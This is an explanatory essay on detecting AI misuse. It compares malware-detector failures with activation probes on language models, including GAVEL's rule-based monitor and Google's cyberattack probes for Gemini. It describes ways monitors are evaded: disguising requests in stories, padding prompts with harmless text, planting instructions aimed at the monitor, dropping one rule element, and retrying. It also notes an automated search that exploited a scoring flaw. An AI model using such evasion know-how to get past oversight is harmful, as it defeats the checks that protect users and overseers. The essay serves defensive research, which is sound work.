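Malware authors can easily add harmless content to a program, but if they remove code the program may stop working. A monotonic classifier takes advantage of this difference. Its score can stay the same or rise when an app gains a feature, but it can never fall. In symbols, if x and x′ are the feature lists of two apps and every number in x′ is at least as large as its counterpart in x, then

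f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a weighted sum, this means that no weight can be negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector uses two features. Feature s is 1 if an app can send text messages, which some malware does to run up charges. Feature g is 1 if the app contains a software library that is common in legitimate apps. The developer has 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps:

| Sends texts (s) | Has library (g) | Malicious apps | Harmless apps |
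|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 340 |
| 1 | 0 | 85 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 |

An ordinary detector might compute 3s − 2g and flag any app that scores above 2. It flags the apps that send texts and lack the library, so it catches 85 malicious apps with 10 false alarms. If the malware authors add the library to their apps, the scores of those 85 fall from 3 to 1 and the detector catches none.

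A monotonic detector can't use −2 as a weight, so the developer changes it to 0 and the score becomes 3s. The detector now catches 90 malicious apps, even after their authors add the library. But it also flags the 50 harmless messaging apps that the old detector cleared because they contained the library, which raises the false alarms from 10 to 60. If the developer can accept only 10 false alarms, they can't use any monotonic detector with these two features, because every monotonic rule that flags any apps flags at least 50 harmless ones.

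Real detectors have thousands of features, so they lose less. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate was about 13% lower, which its developers called the cost of security.

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, avoids most of this drawback. A neural network converts each feature of an app to a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position instead of adding the lists. With the points from the example, an app with both features has a sum of 3 − 2 = 1 but a maximum of 3, so the library can't cancel the text messages. A monotonic classifier then turns the maximums into a score. MalSets matched the best existing detectors on unaltered apps, and none of five families of attack evaded it. However, the tests covered only attackers who add content, not those who remove code or disguise it, for example with mutation engines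 or crypting services.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalizes the idea. A developer can use only features that attackers find hard to change, or combine a monotonic classifier with features whose values attackers can only increase. Any robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features.

It is hard to see which activations would qualify. When a user adds a sentence to a prompt, some activations rise and others fall. A monitor that takes the highest score of any token would be monotonic in a limited sense. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so text added later can't lower the scores of earlier tokens. But earlier text can affect the activations of everything after it.

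### Testing a detector on later programs

A detector can also get worse because programs change. Malware authors write new families, and ordinary developers adopt new tools. Researchers call this concept drift, which is distribution shift that develops over time.

The usual way to test a classifier hides the problem. Researchers shuffle their examples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat this for each part. A detector may therefore be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Its training data then probably contains close relatives of the malware in the test, including later versions that did not exist when the test apps appeared.

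Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *TESSERACT* using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious, which is close to estimates of the real share. They tested Drebin and another research detector, MaMaDroid, first on shuffled apps and then by training on apps from 2014 and testing on those from the following two years. The scores are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real (F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)).

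| Detector | Shuffled apps | Train on 2014, test on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

A deep-learning detector with the same features as Drebin averaged 0.64 over the two years, although Drebin did better in the first few months.

MaMaDroid's developers reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, but 86% of the apps in that test were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even on later apps. That is only slightly better than flagging every app, which would give a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.95.

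Malware authors did try to evade scanners during these years, which may have contributed to the decline, but they had little reason to test against two research prototypes. Much of the decline probably came from changes unrelated to these detectors, and a probe could similarly decay as people find new uses for a model. Retraining helps, but an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

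The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 held up much better. Its area under the precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision as the threshold loosens to catch more malware, showed almost no loss over the 12 weeks after its training data ended. It seems to have recognised new versions of known malware, which make up most of the malware that appears in a few months. It scored lower on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from its training data, and lowest on 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had missed at first.

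| Malicious files in the test | Score | Malicious share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| All malware from the last 12 weeks | 0.997 | 50% |
| New families | 0.899 | 0.9% |
| Files that every product first missed | 0.572 | 2% |

Some of the drop occurs because precision falls when malicious files are rare. But the new families were rarer than the missed files and still scored much higher, so the missed files were harder to detect. The malware writers can't have tested these files against this classifier, because it did not exist yet. Whatever got the files past some 70 commercial products also worked on a new detector trained on millions of other files. If probes share blind spots to the same extent, a developer can't rely on a new or secret probe to catch what the existing ones miss.

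### Detecting the packer instead of the malware

A classifier can also do well in tests by learning a trait that is common in malware but isn't itself harmful, such as packing. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores it when it runs, much as an encrypted virus decrypts its own body. Packing is weak evidence of malice because legitimate software companies use packers too. In three years of data from one security company, about 75% of malicious programs and up to 50% of harmless ones were packed.

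Aghakhani and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,543 features and varied which programs were packed. In one experiment, all the malicious training programs were packed and none of the harmless ones were. The classifier wrongly flagged 23.4% of new harmless programs that were packed, compared with 2.6% of those that were not. A test with the same mix as the training data would have shown only the lower rate.

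The researchers then did their own packing, using nine packers. They used four for the harmless training programs and the other five for the malicious ones, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. The classifier was right between 0.01% and 12.57% of the time, depending on how the researchers divided the packers, while guessing would have been right half the time. It had learned to classify programs by their packer, so the swap made it label most of them wrongly.

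When malicious and benign programs used the same packers, the classifier had to rely on differences other than the packer. It did fairly well, with a false positive rate of about 12% and a recall of about 89%, because most packers leave some traces of the original file. But these traces were often poor evidence of what the program did, and they varied between packers. When the researchers left one packer out of training, the false positive rate on programs packed with it ranged from 5% to 83%.

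They also wrote their own packer, which encrypted the entire program and should have hidden anything useful to the classifier. The classifier was still right 73% of the time, because the harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger than the malicious ones and encryption doesn't hide a file's size. When the researchers removed the size-related features and chose the others from a balanced sample, accuracy fell to 50%.

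Commercial products did no better. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs for each packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six products that used machine learning to classify programs without running them. Depending on the product and the packer, they flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless programs, and they flagged malicious programs at nearly the same rates. With a packer called PELock, for example, one product flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs and 81.7% of the malicious ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that a program was malicious.

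Such errors can spread to new detectors, because many researchers take their training labels from VirusTotal. If several products flag a harmless packed program, it may enter the next training set as malware. A developer who uses one language model to label examples for a probe risks the same problem. The probe can learn the model's mistakes, and a test that uses labels from the same model will count those mistakes as correct.

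### Probes that learn the form of a request

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in probes for harmful requests. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but they recognised between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful sets, depending on the training data and on which of seven language models was probed.

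In the worst cases, the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of instructions. A probe can separate the two sets partly by distinguishing questions from instructions, and a probe that does so will tend to miss harmful instructions. This would be the same mistake as a malware detector learning which packer a program used.

To test whether the probes responded to the form of a prompt, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the wording around it, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts as well, the probes passed 83% to 100% of them. Individual words also misled the probes, which flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts like "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counted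 words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets, so the probes' high scores there were no evidence that they had learned more than word patterns.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single pair of prompt sets, and more varied examples would probably have prevented some of these errors. Probes may be easier to repair than the classifiers in the packing study. Full encryption removes nearly all the useful information from a file, while a model's activations can still contain information that a badly trained probe doesn't use, as von Klinski and colleagues found with lies. But a developer can't balance the training data for a correlate that nobody has noticed.

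## GAVEL: signature-style rules over a model's activations

A probe trained on whole harmful conversations can learn anything they have in common, such as their topic. To avoid this, *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting smaller things, such as making a threat or discussing tax. People then write rules that state which combinations of these a model must not produce.

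The idea comes from how security teams share detection rules. With YARA, a tool for describing malware, an analyst names several patterns and combines them in a condition, such as "A, and either B or C". Anyone with YARA can run the rule on their own files. Snort does the same for network traffic. One organisation can analyse a new attack and publish a rule so that others don't have to repeat the work.

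GAVEL's developers want a similar open collection of rules for language models, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*. The article announced their talk at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference and described GAVEL as still a research project. Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues (2026) imagine governments and volunteers publishing rule sets that a model's owner can copy and edit, according to their slides for ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper.

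### Cognitive elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues defined 23 "cognitive elements" for GAVEL to detect. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as threatening someone or pretending to be human. The other seven are topics, including taxation, elections and payment tools.

To train a detector for threats, a developer starts with a few hundred threatening sentences, which GPT-4.1 wrote for the experiments. The developer asks the model to think about making threats while it revises each sentence, and records the activations as it writes. The detector was less accurate when the researchers only fed the sentences to the model. They recorded the output of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, in the middle and later layers. Average recall was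 95.5% with these activations, compared with 82.3% for the others they tried.

A small neural network learns to detect all 23 elements from 300 examples of each. It processes the activations five tokens at a time and gives each element a separate probability, so it can detect several at once.

Developers can share the sentences and rules, but each has to train a detector for their own model because networks represent information differently. A byte signature works wherever the scanner runs, without this step. Developers can write new rules from a detector's existing elements without retraining it, but adding an element requires retraining. The same sentences and rules worked on four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, though detection was sometimes noisier on the weaker ones.

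### Evaluating a rule

The rule for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away information or access, is

create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

"Click" and "provide" stand for instructions to the user to do those things. As the model generates text, GAVEL records which elements have appeared and checks the rule against the record. In the experiments, an element stayed on the record until the conversation ended, though a developer can set a shorter window. Suppose a user asks for a text message in a bank's name:

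| The model has just written | Create content | Click | Provide | Personal information | Rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An introduction to the draft | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A sentence about a problem with an account | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A request to follow a link | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

When a rule matches, GAVEL can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply, or change the activations to steer the model away from the behaviour. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only detection.

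Requiring several elements reduces false alarms. Suppose a harmless conversation has 1,000 tokens, split into 200 groups of five, and each group has a 0.1% chance of falsely showing a given element. The monitor would then falsely detect that element in 18% of such conversations (1 − 0.999^200). If a rule requires two such elements and their errors are independent, it would match only about 3% of them.

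A developer who wants to adjust the sensitivity can use a score instead of a yes or no. For k elements joined by AND, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the score is

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Two elements at 0.9 give a combined score of 0.9, but elements at 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.10, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. A conversation is therefore not flagged if even one element is missing. This protects harmless users, but it also lets an evader escape detection by hiding only one element.

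### Test results

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse: phishing, attacks on databases, encouraging delusions, anti-LGBTQ content, racist content, election propaganda, and scams involving taxes, romance or online shopping. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related subjects. The researchers used 50 of the harmful conversations to set thresholds. The table gives average results on Mistral-7B for GAVEL and five of the eight detectors they compared it with.

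| Detector | What it examines | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Elements in activations | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier | Activations, trained on whole harmful conversations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Text | 0.69 | 0.69 | under 1% |
| CAST | One direction in activations per kind of misuse | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |
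| Perspective (Google) | Text | 0.53 | 0.55 | 2% |

Some of these comparisons are weak tests of GAVEL. OpenAI's service, which is meant for things like hate speech and self-harm, caught almost none of the scams. The activation classifier is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of activations as GAVEL. It wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none.

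On everyday conversations, by contrast, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the activation classifier. It flagged 8.8% of a sample from UltraChat, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, while the classifier flagged 3%. On DialogSum, a set of dialogues between people, GAVEL flagged 0.8% and the classifier almost none. At 8.8%, a million harmless conversations would set off 88,000 false alarms, so a developer couldn't block every flagged reply or afford to have people check the alarms.

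The rules may explain some of this. A newsletter that asks readers to follow a link to register contains created content and an instruction to click, so it satisfies the phishing rule. The election rule is "create content AND electoral politics", which covers a neutral article about a vote as well as propaganda. The record lasted for the whole conversation, so an essay early on and an unrelated instruction to click much later could also satisfy the phishing rule together.

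Yet GAVEL flagged only 1% of the harmless election conversations. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the same conversations when the researchers gave it the definitions behind the rules. Without the definitions, GPT-4 flagged none of them, but it also missed a third of the propaganda. A likely explanation is that GAVEL's detector had learned something narrower than "create content" or "electoral politics", since its few hundred training sentences determine what each element means in practice. That weakens the claim that people can audit the rules by reading them, because an auditor who reads that a rule requires a threat still has to test the detector to find out what it counts as a threat.

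GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations, including the assistant's side. A shared style may have made the elements easier to detect, and Mistral-7B was processing misconduct that another model had written. The researchers also used an automatic tool to write rules and training sentences for three existing collections of harmful text. Recall ranged from 76% on phishing to 98% on homophobia. However, they report no false positive rates for this test, and a detector that flagged everything would have had 100% recall.

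GAVEL needs little computation. Mistral-7B took 31.8 milliseconds per token on one graphics card, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds, an increase of less than 1%. It also used about 150 megabytes of the card's memory.

### Rewording, translation and distraction

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tried to hide the misuse by mixing in large amounts of harmless text, adding instructions meant to make a monitor abandon its task, or having a language model rewrite the conversation to avoid detection. The table compares GAVEL's recall with that of GPT-4, which read the text and had the definitions behind the rules. The averages cover all nine kinds of misuse.

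| Test | GAVEL, average | GPT-4, average | GAVEL, tax scams | GPT-4, tax scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 94% | 94% | 86% | 96% |
| Harmless text mixed in | 94% | 23% | 86% | 0% |
| Instructions to the monitor | 94% | 56% | 86% | 28% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 95% | 84% | 71% | 91% |

Instructions had little effect on GAVEL's detector, as expected, because it doesn't follow instructions. It resists harmless text because none of the nine rules contains a NOT, so adding elements can never stop a rule from matching. In this respect the rules are monotonic, like the malware classifiers that resist added content.

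The rules also worked in other languages, although the training sentences were in English. For the four kinds of misuse tested in translation, recall was 95% to 97% in Spanish and 86% to 98% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 2%.

In another test, a model covertly promoted a medical service while pretending to give neutral advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations with a false positive rate of 1%, while GPT-4 caught 24% with no false positives. This is the best evidence in the paper that activations can reveal something a reader of the text would miss.

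Rewriting did reduce GAVEL's recall on tax scams, from 86% to 71%. The rule for these is "threaten AND taxation", but a scammer can run a tax scam without an open threat, for example by promising a refund. GPT-4 caught every rewritten tax scam without the definitions, so the conversations were still recognisable as scams. Perhaps the rewriting removed or softened the threat. If so, the model's activations may still have contained the information needed to detect the scam, and the rule failed because it described only one version of it.

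### Is intent harder to disguise than wording?

Rozenfeld and colleagues recognise that an adversary might get a model to do harm without activating the elements in a rule, but they argue that this would be difficult because avoiding them would undermine the attack. For example, someone who wants a model to threaten victims needs it to produce threats, however it words them. This applies the argument that harm must show in activations to the parts of a harmful act.

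The example is a tax scam that depends on a threat, and rewording worked best in that case. The reply holds only for elements the harm requires. A message that steals a password has to get it from the victim, so "provide" or something like it is hard to avoid. But a threat is only one of several ways to pressure someone.

Even where an element is essential, the experiments show only that changes to the wording, language and surrounding text usually leave it detectable. In the rewriting test, the model was given general instructions to avoid detection, such as using subtle language. It didn't search for text that lowered GAVEL's scores, and nobody trained the monitored model to change its activations. The paper leaves attacks on the elements themselves to future work.

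*Activation Monitoring* (2024) provides some independent support for the comparison with text. It reports that activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever level of access the attacker had. This does not show that activation monitors cannot be evaded.

### Publishing the rules

Publishing a rule helps defenders who could not have written it themselves. It also lets outsiders object to the rule, as a journalist might if a model's owner blocked all content about elections. But it also gives an evader a list of the rule's elements, and avoiding any one of them may help. Rozenfeld and colleagues have also released their code and training sentences, so an attacker with an open model can train a similar detector and privately test evasions against it.

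Antivirus companies treat their signatures as trade secrets, but secrecy has protected them less than they might have hoped. In *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016), Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues approximated most of the signatures in their sample by observing how scanners reacted to files. TrustedSec's *The defensive stack is exposed* adds that anyone can study the detection logic that a product installs on a customer's computer, and that AI has made this faster. A monitor on a developer's own servers is less exposed, so the developer has more to lose by publishing its rules than an antivirus company does.

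Sharing could also make defences more alike. Only about 5% of the signatures that Wressnegger and colleagues recovered fully overlapped with another company's, so malware that evaded one product could still match a different signature in another. If many developers adopted the same rules, any missing rule or gap in a rule would affect them all, even though their detectors would differ because each developer trains one on a different model. GAVEL allows developers to compromise by using public rules for common misuse and adding private elements and rules of their own.

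### Context and coverage

A pattern can match harmless data if nothing checks its context. Wressnegger and colleagues placed signatures in ordinary Windows programs such as Calculator and Paint, and on average 68% of them set off the scanner. The figure ranged from 23% to 95% across products, so some evidently checked more of the context than others.

GAVEL's elements carry more context than a string of bytes, because a token's activations reflect the text before it. In one harmless lesson about databases, the assistant mentioned that a query might return arbitrary results. All the other detectors flagged the conversation, but GAVEL did not, because its rule requires the model to write a faulty query. Still, the tax rule has no condition for fiction, so it could flag a novelist's scene with a menacing tax inspector, which contains both a threat and taxation.

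A developer could add "AND NOT fiction" to a rule, but then a scammer could present the request as a story, just as malware authors could imitate the video game that Cylance's detector trusted. Adding the NOT also makes the rule non-monotonic.

The rules also cover only misuse that someone has described. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise rule writers to choose a concrete case, such as automating a financial scam by phone, and to avoid categories as broad as "all phone scams". This reduces false alarms but leaves gaps between the rules. Some rules cover more than their names suggest. The shopping rule requires personal information, a means of payment and an instruction to the user, so it could also catch a caller who claims that a relative needs bail. None of the nine rules would catch instructions for a chemical weapon, because none of the 23 elements concerns chemistry.

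New rules will always lag behind new misuse unless their writers anticipate it. Cisco Talos' *LLM Detection Whitepaper* (2024) recommends that writers of conventional detection rules look for ways around them before attackers do, then update the rules. It describes this work as continuous and time-consuming. GAVEL's automatic tool should reduce the work of writing a rule, but someone still has to think of the misuse and describe it.

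## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

GAVEL is still a research project, but Google already runs probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the January 2026 study that informed these probes, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probe designs on prompts unlike most of the training examples. Some prompts differed in ordinary ways, such as length, and others differed because someone had disguised an attack. The researchers largely solved the problem of length but made little progress on detecting disguised attacks.

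### Attack requests and ordinary security work

The probes classify the user's prompt as harmless or as a request for help with an attack. This is hard because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. A student may ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask Gemini to look for vulnerabilities in some code. Both requests resemble an attacker's, and the second also resembles everyday programming.

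Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included 1,928 short attack requests, which security experts selected and labelled, but only 41 attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. The training data for most of the probes included no long prompts.

Long prompts are common in programming, where a user may give the model an entire software project along with a question about it. The researchers built long test prompts by adding public code to short requests. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the attack request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last block of code.

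### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

A linear probe can score every token, but a monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest solution is to take the mean:

mean score = (1/n) × Σⱼ (w·xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and Σⱼ means the sum over all tokens. In a long prompt, a few high scores barely affect the mean.

An attention probe gives some tokens more influence than others. A small neural network first converts each token's activations to a shorter list, yⱼ. The probe then computes a weighted average:

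attention score = Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ) × (v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ e^(q·yⱼ)

The list v determines a token's score and the list q determines how much that score counts. The probe learns both in training. It usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results.

The MultiMax probe replaces the average with the highest score:

MultiMax score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

For each head, the probe uses only the highest-scoring token, then adds up the results across all heads.

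Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt has five tokens with scores of 1, 6, 5, −1 and −1, and that the monitor raises an alarm above 1. A probe that averages the scores gives 10/5 = 2. A MultiMax probe with one head gives 6. An attention probe that gives the two high-scoring tokens 100 times the weight of the others gives (1 + 600 + 500 − 1 − 1)/203, or about 5.4. All three probes raise an alarm. The table shows what happens when the user adds harmless tokens that each score −1.

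| Harmless tokens added | Mean | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 95 | −0.85 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 6 |

An attention probe can pick out two important tokens among a hundred, but a million unimportant tokens together outweigh them. Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in their tests, where their attention probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. The mean probe missed 99% of the long ones.

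A signature scanner doesn't have this problem, because it flags a match no matter how much harmless code surrounds it. MultiMax gives a probe nearly the same property, as MalSets did for a malware classifier. However, text placed before an attack can still change the attack's activations.

Taking the maximum makes every extra token another chance for a false alarm. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

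The researchers' preferred design is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. A stray high score counts for less than several high scores together. For example, with plain averages over two tokens, the neighbouring 6 and 5 would give 5.5, while a lone 6 beside a −1 would give 2.5.

Training on long prompts also worked. An ordinary attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks. But the activations for so many tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

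### Error rates by test set

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests from their text. "Rolling" is the preferred design with ten-token windows, and "AlphaEvolve" is a design from an automated search. The first four rows give false positive rates, and the next five give the share of attacks missed.

| Test set | Mean | Attention | Rolling | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
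|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless: short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless: multi-turn security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| Attacks: short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks: long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
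| Attacks: multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
| Attacks: existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Attacks: automated red teaming | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

The new designs nearly eliminated the problem with long prompts. They helped much less with conversations in which the user's purpose emerges gradually, where the rolling probe still missed about a quarter of attacks. Some results are based on few examples. The percentages for harmless multi-turn conversations are consistent with a set of only 61, in which one conversation changes the rate by 1.6 points.

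The weighted error in the last row reflects how much Google minds each kind of mistake. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions 2. For Flash, the average rates in these three groups are 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives

(50 × 0.5 + 5 × 11.5 + 2 × 16.9) / 57 ≈ 2.04

A classifier with a weighted error of 2% can therefore have a miss rate above 10%. One version of the rolling probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, slightly worse than 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that it outperformed every language model they tested. The uncertainties are wide, so it is safer to conclude that the best probes came close to these models.

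The researchers also used the weighted error, measured on separate data, to set each probe's threshold. At first they gave missed attacks a weight of 1, and the rolling probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 70% of the attacks in the red-teaming set. Changing the weight to 5 reduced the misses to 42.5% and raised the false positive rate to 0.7%.

At 0.7%, a million harmless prompts would still set off about 7,000 false alarms, too many for Google to block every flagged prompt.

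### Passing doubtful prompts to a language model

A cascade can avoid many of these mistakes. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for the probe's score s:

- If s ≤ τ₁, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
- If τ₁ < s < τ₂, a language model decides.
- If s ≥ τ₂, the cascade treats the prompt as an attack.

For example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, a prompt that scored 0.1 would pass, one that scored 0.6 would go to Flash, and one that scored 0.97 would set off the alarm.

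The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers, so nearly all the cost of the cascade comes from the prompts the probe passes on. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. If all prompts are the same length, that budget is enough for Flash to read about 2% of them. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8%, although this figure is given as about 3% for the same setting in an appendix to the study.

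Passing more prompts than this to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was often right where Flash was wrong. The two detectors make partly different mistakes, so combining them can work better than using either alone. Antivirus products combine signatures with heuristic rules for a similar reason. The uncertainties overlap for these results too, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

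In theory, a developer could fine-tune the cost by choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds for each prompt. But a user whose prompt failed could then resend it unchanged until they got the more favourable pair. The setting with the lowest error avoids this problem because it uses one fixed pair.

If a disguise lowers an attack's probe score below τ₁, the cascade misses the attack even if Flash would have detected it, because the prompt never reaches Flash. A developer can lower τ₁ to reduce this risk, but then has to pay for Flash to check more prompts.

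### Automated search for probe designs

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from a simple attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs. Early in the search it rediscovered MultiMax, with an added step that learns how much weight to give each head. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value in the prompt.

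The researchers estimate that the search removed about half of the gap between the original attention probe and perfect performance. The improvement was smaller in the final comparison, where the weighted error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. A probe's score varies somewhat with its random starting point, so a search that keeps the best of thousands of results will keep some that were merely lucky. The search also used some long prompts to score its candidates, so its success on long prompts is not purely generalisation from short ones.

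The choice of probe design still mattered far more than the random starting point. The researchers trained each of their main designs from 100 random starting points. Picking the best one using separate data typically reduced the weighted error by 0.3 percentage points, while switching from the mean probe to the best design reduced it by about 4.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve attacks. The scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success, so early runs sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the server. The researchers then changed the rule. An automated search optimises whatever the score measures, so it can improve a detector, find a way around one, or exploit a mistake in the scoring.

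### Repairing ordinary distribution shift

Long prompts expose a flaw in how some probes combine token scores, and a developer who understands the flaw can fix it. Generic decryption improved virus scanners in a similar way. Programmers who paste large projects into Gemini aren't trying to evade anything, so they have no reason to change their behaviour when Google improves its probe. The fix can therefore last unless people's habits change for other reasons, as happened with the malware classifiers that lost accuracy over time.

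Later studies have found similar fixes for other ordinary changes. *Latent Undertow* (2026) examines typos, which can make a probe misclassify a request that the model still understands. A typo greatly changes the activations at the misspelled token, but the effect fades over later tokens. The researchers therefore added a short piece of text after the user's message, for the probe alone, and read the activations there. This left a loss of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 3.7 when they instead trained the probe on examples with typos.

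MultiMax changes how the probe combines evidence, and the added text changes where the probe reads activations, so neither repair depends on teaching the probe what harm looks like. More varied training examples help with other problems. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that probes for planted instructions lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data when their training sets were larger. Kramár and colleagues also conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

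Probes also have to work on new versions of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by how they relate to those of a set of reference examples, or anchors, so that probes can work across models. On one model, probes trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another had an AUROC of 75.3% with anchors and 63.0% without. When the anchored probes were also moved to a different model, they still scored 7.4 points higher than standard probes used on their original model. Anchors did not help on another task, where anchored probes averaged 77.9% and standard ones 78.3%.

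### Attackers who disguise their requests

For the test on existing jailbreaks, Kramár and colleagues applied published methods for altering prompts to known attack requests. The rolling probe missed only 2.4% of the resulting prompts, although it had never trained on jailbreaks. But these methods were fixed before the probe existed, and in that respect the test resembles running a scanner on a collection of old malware.

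For the red-teaming test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack request to hide it in a longer story. A rewrite could accidentally make a request harmless, in which case the monitor would be right to pass it, so the researchers had another model judge Gemini's reply. An attempt succeeded only if it got past the monitor and produced a reply at least as harmful as the reply a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

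Disguising prompts raised the rolling probe's miss rate from 8.6% to 42.5%. That was hardly better than the ordinary attention probe's 43.4%, even though the rolling probe had nearly solved the problem of long prompts. The AlphaEvolve probe missed 27.6%, and Flash missed 20.7%. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations, too many for Google to use it on ordinary traffic.

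Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. They cite research arguing that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible, for language-model classifiers as well as probes.

Google's attacker was also fairly weak. The researchers first let the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make up to ten attempts at each request, telling it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and whether the reply was harmful. This worked no better than repeating the first attempt from scratch, so the final test used a single attempt. Scan4You's customers presumably learned more from their feedback, but they had a separate result for each of 30 products. Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have been poor at learning from its failures, in which case people and newer models could do better.

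An attacker can get past the probes just by trying repeatedly. After AlphaEvolve improved the instructions for the attacking model, the success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%. If every request were equally easy to disguise and attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time (1 − 0.74^10). Some requests are harder to disguise than others, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a persistent attacker gets many chances unless Google also acts on an account's failed attempts.

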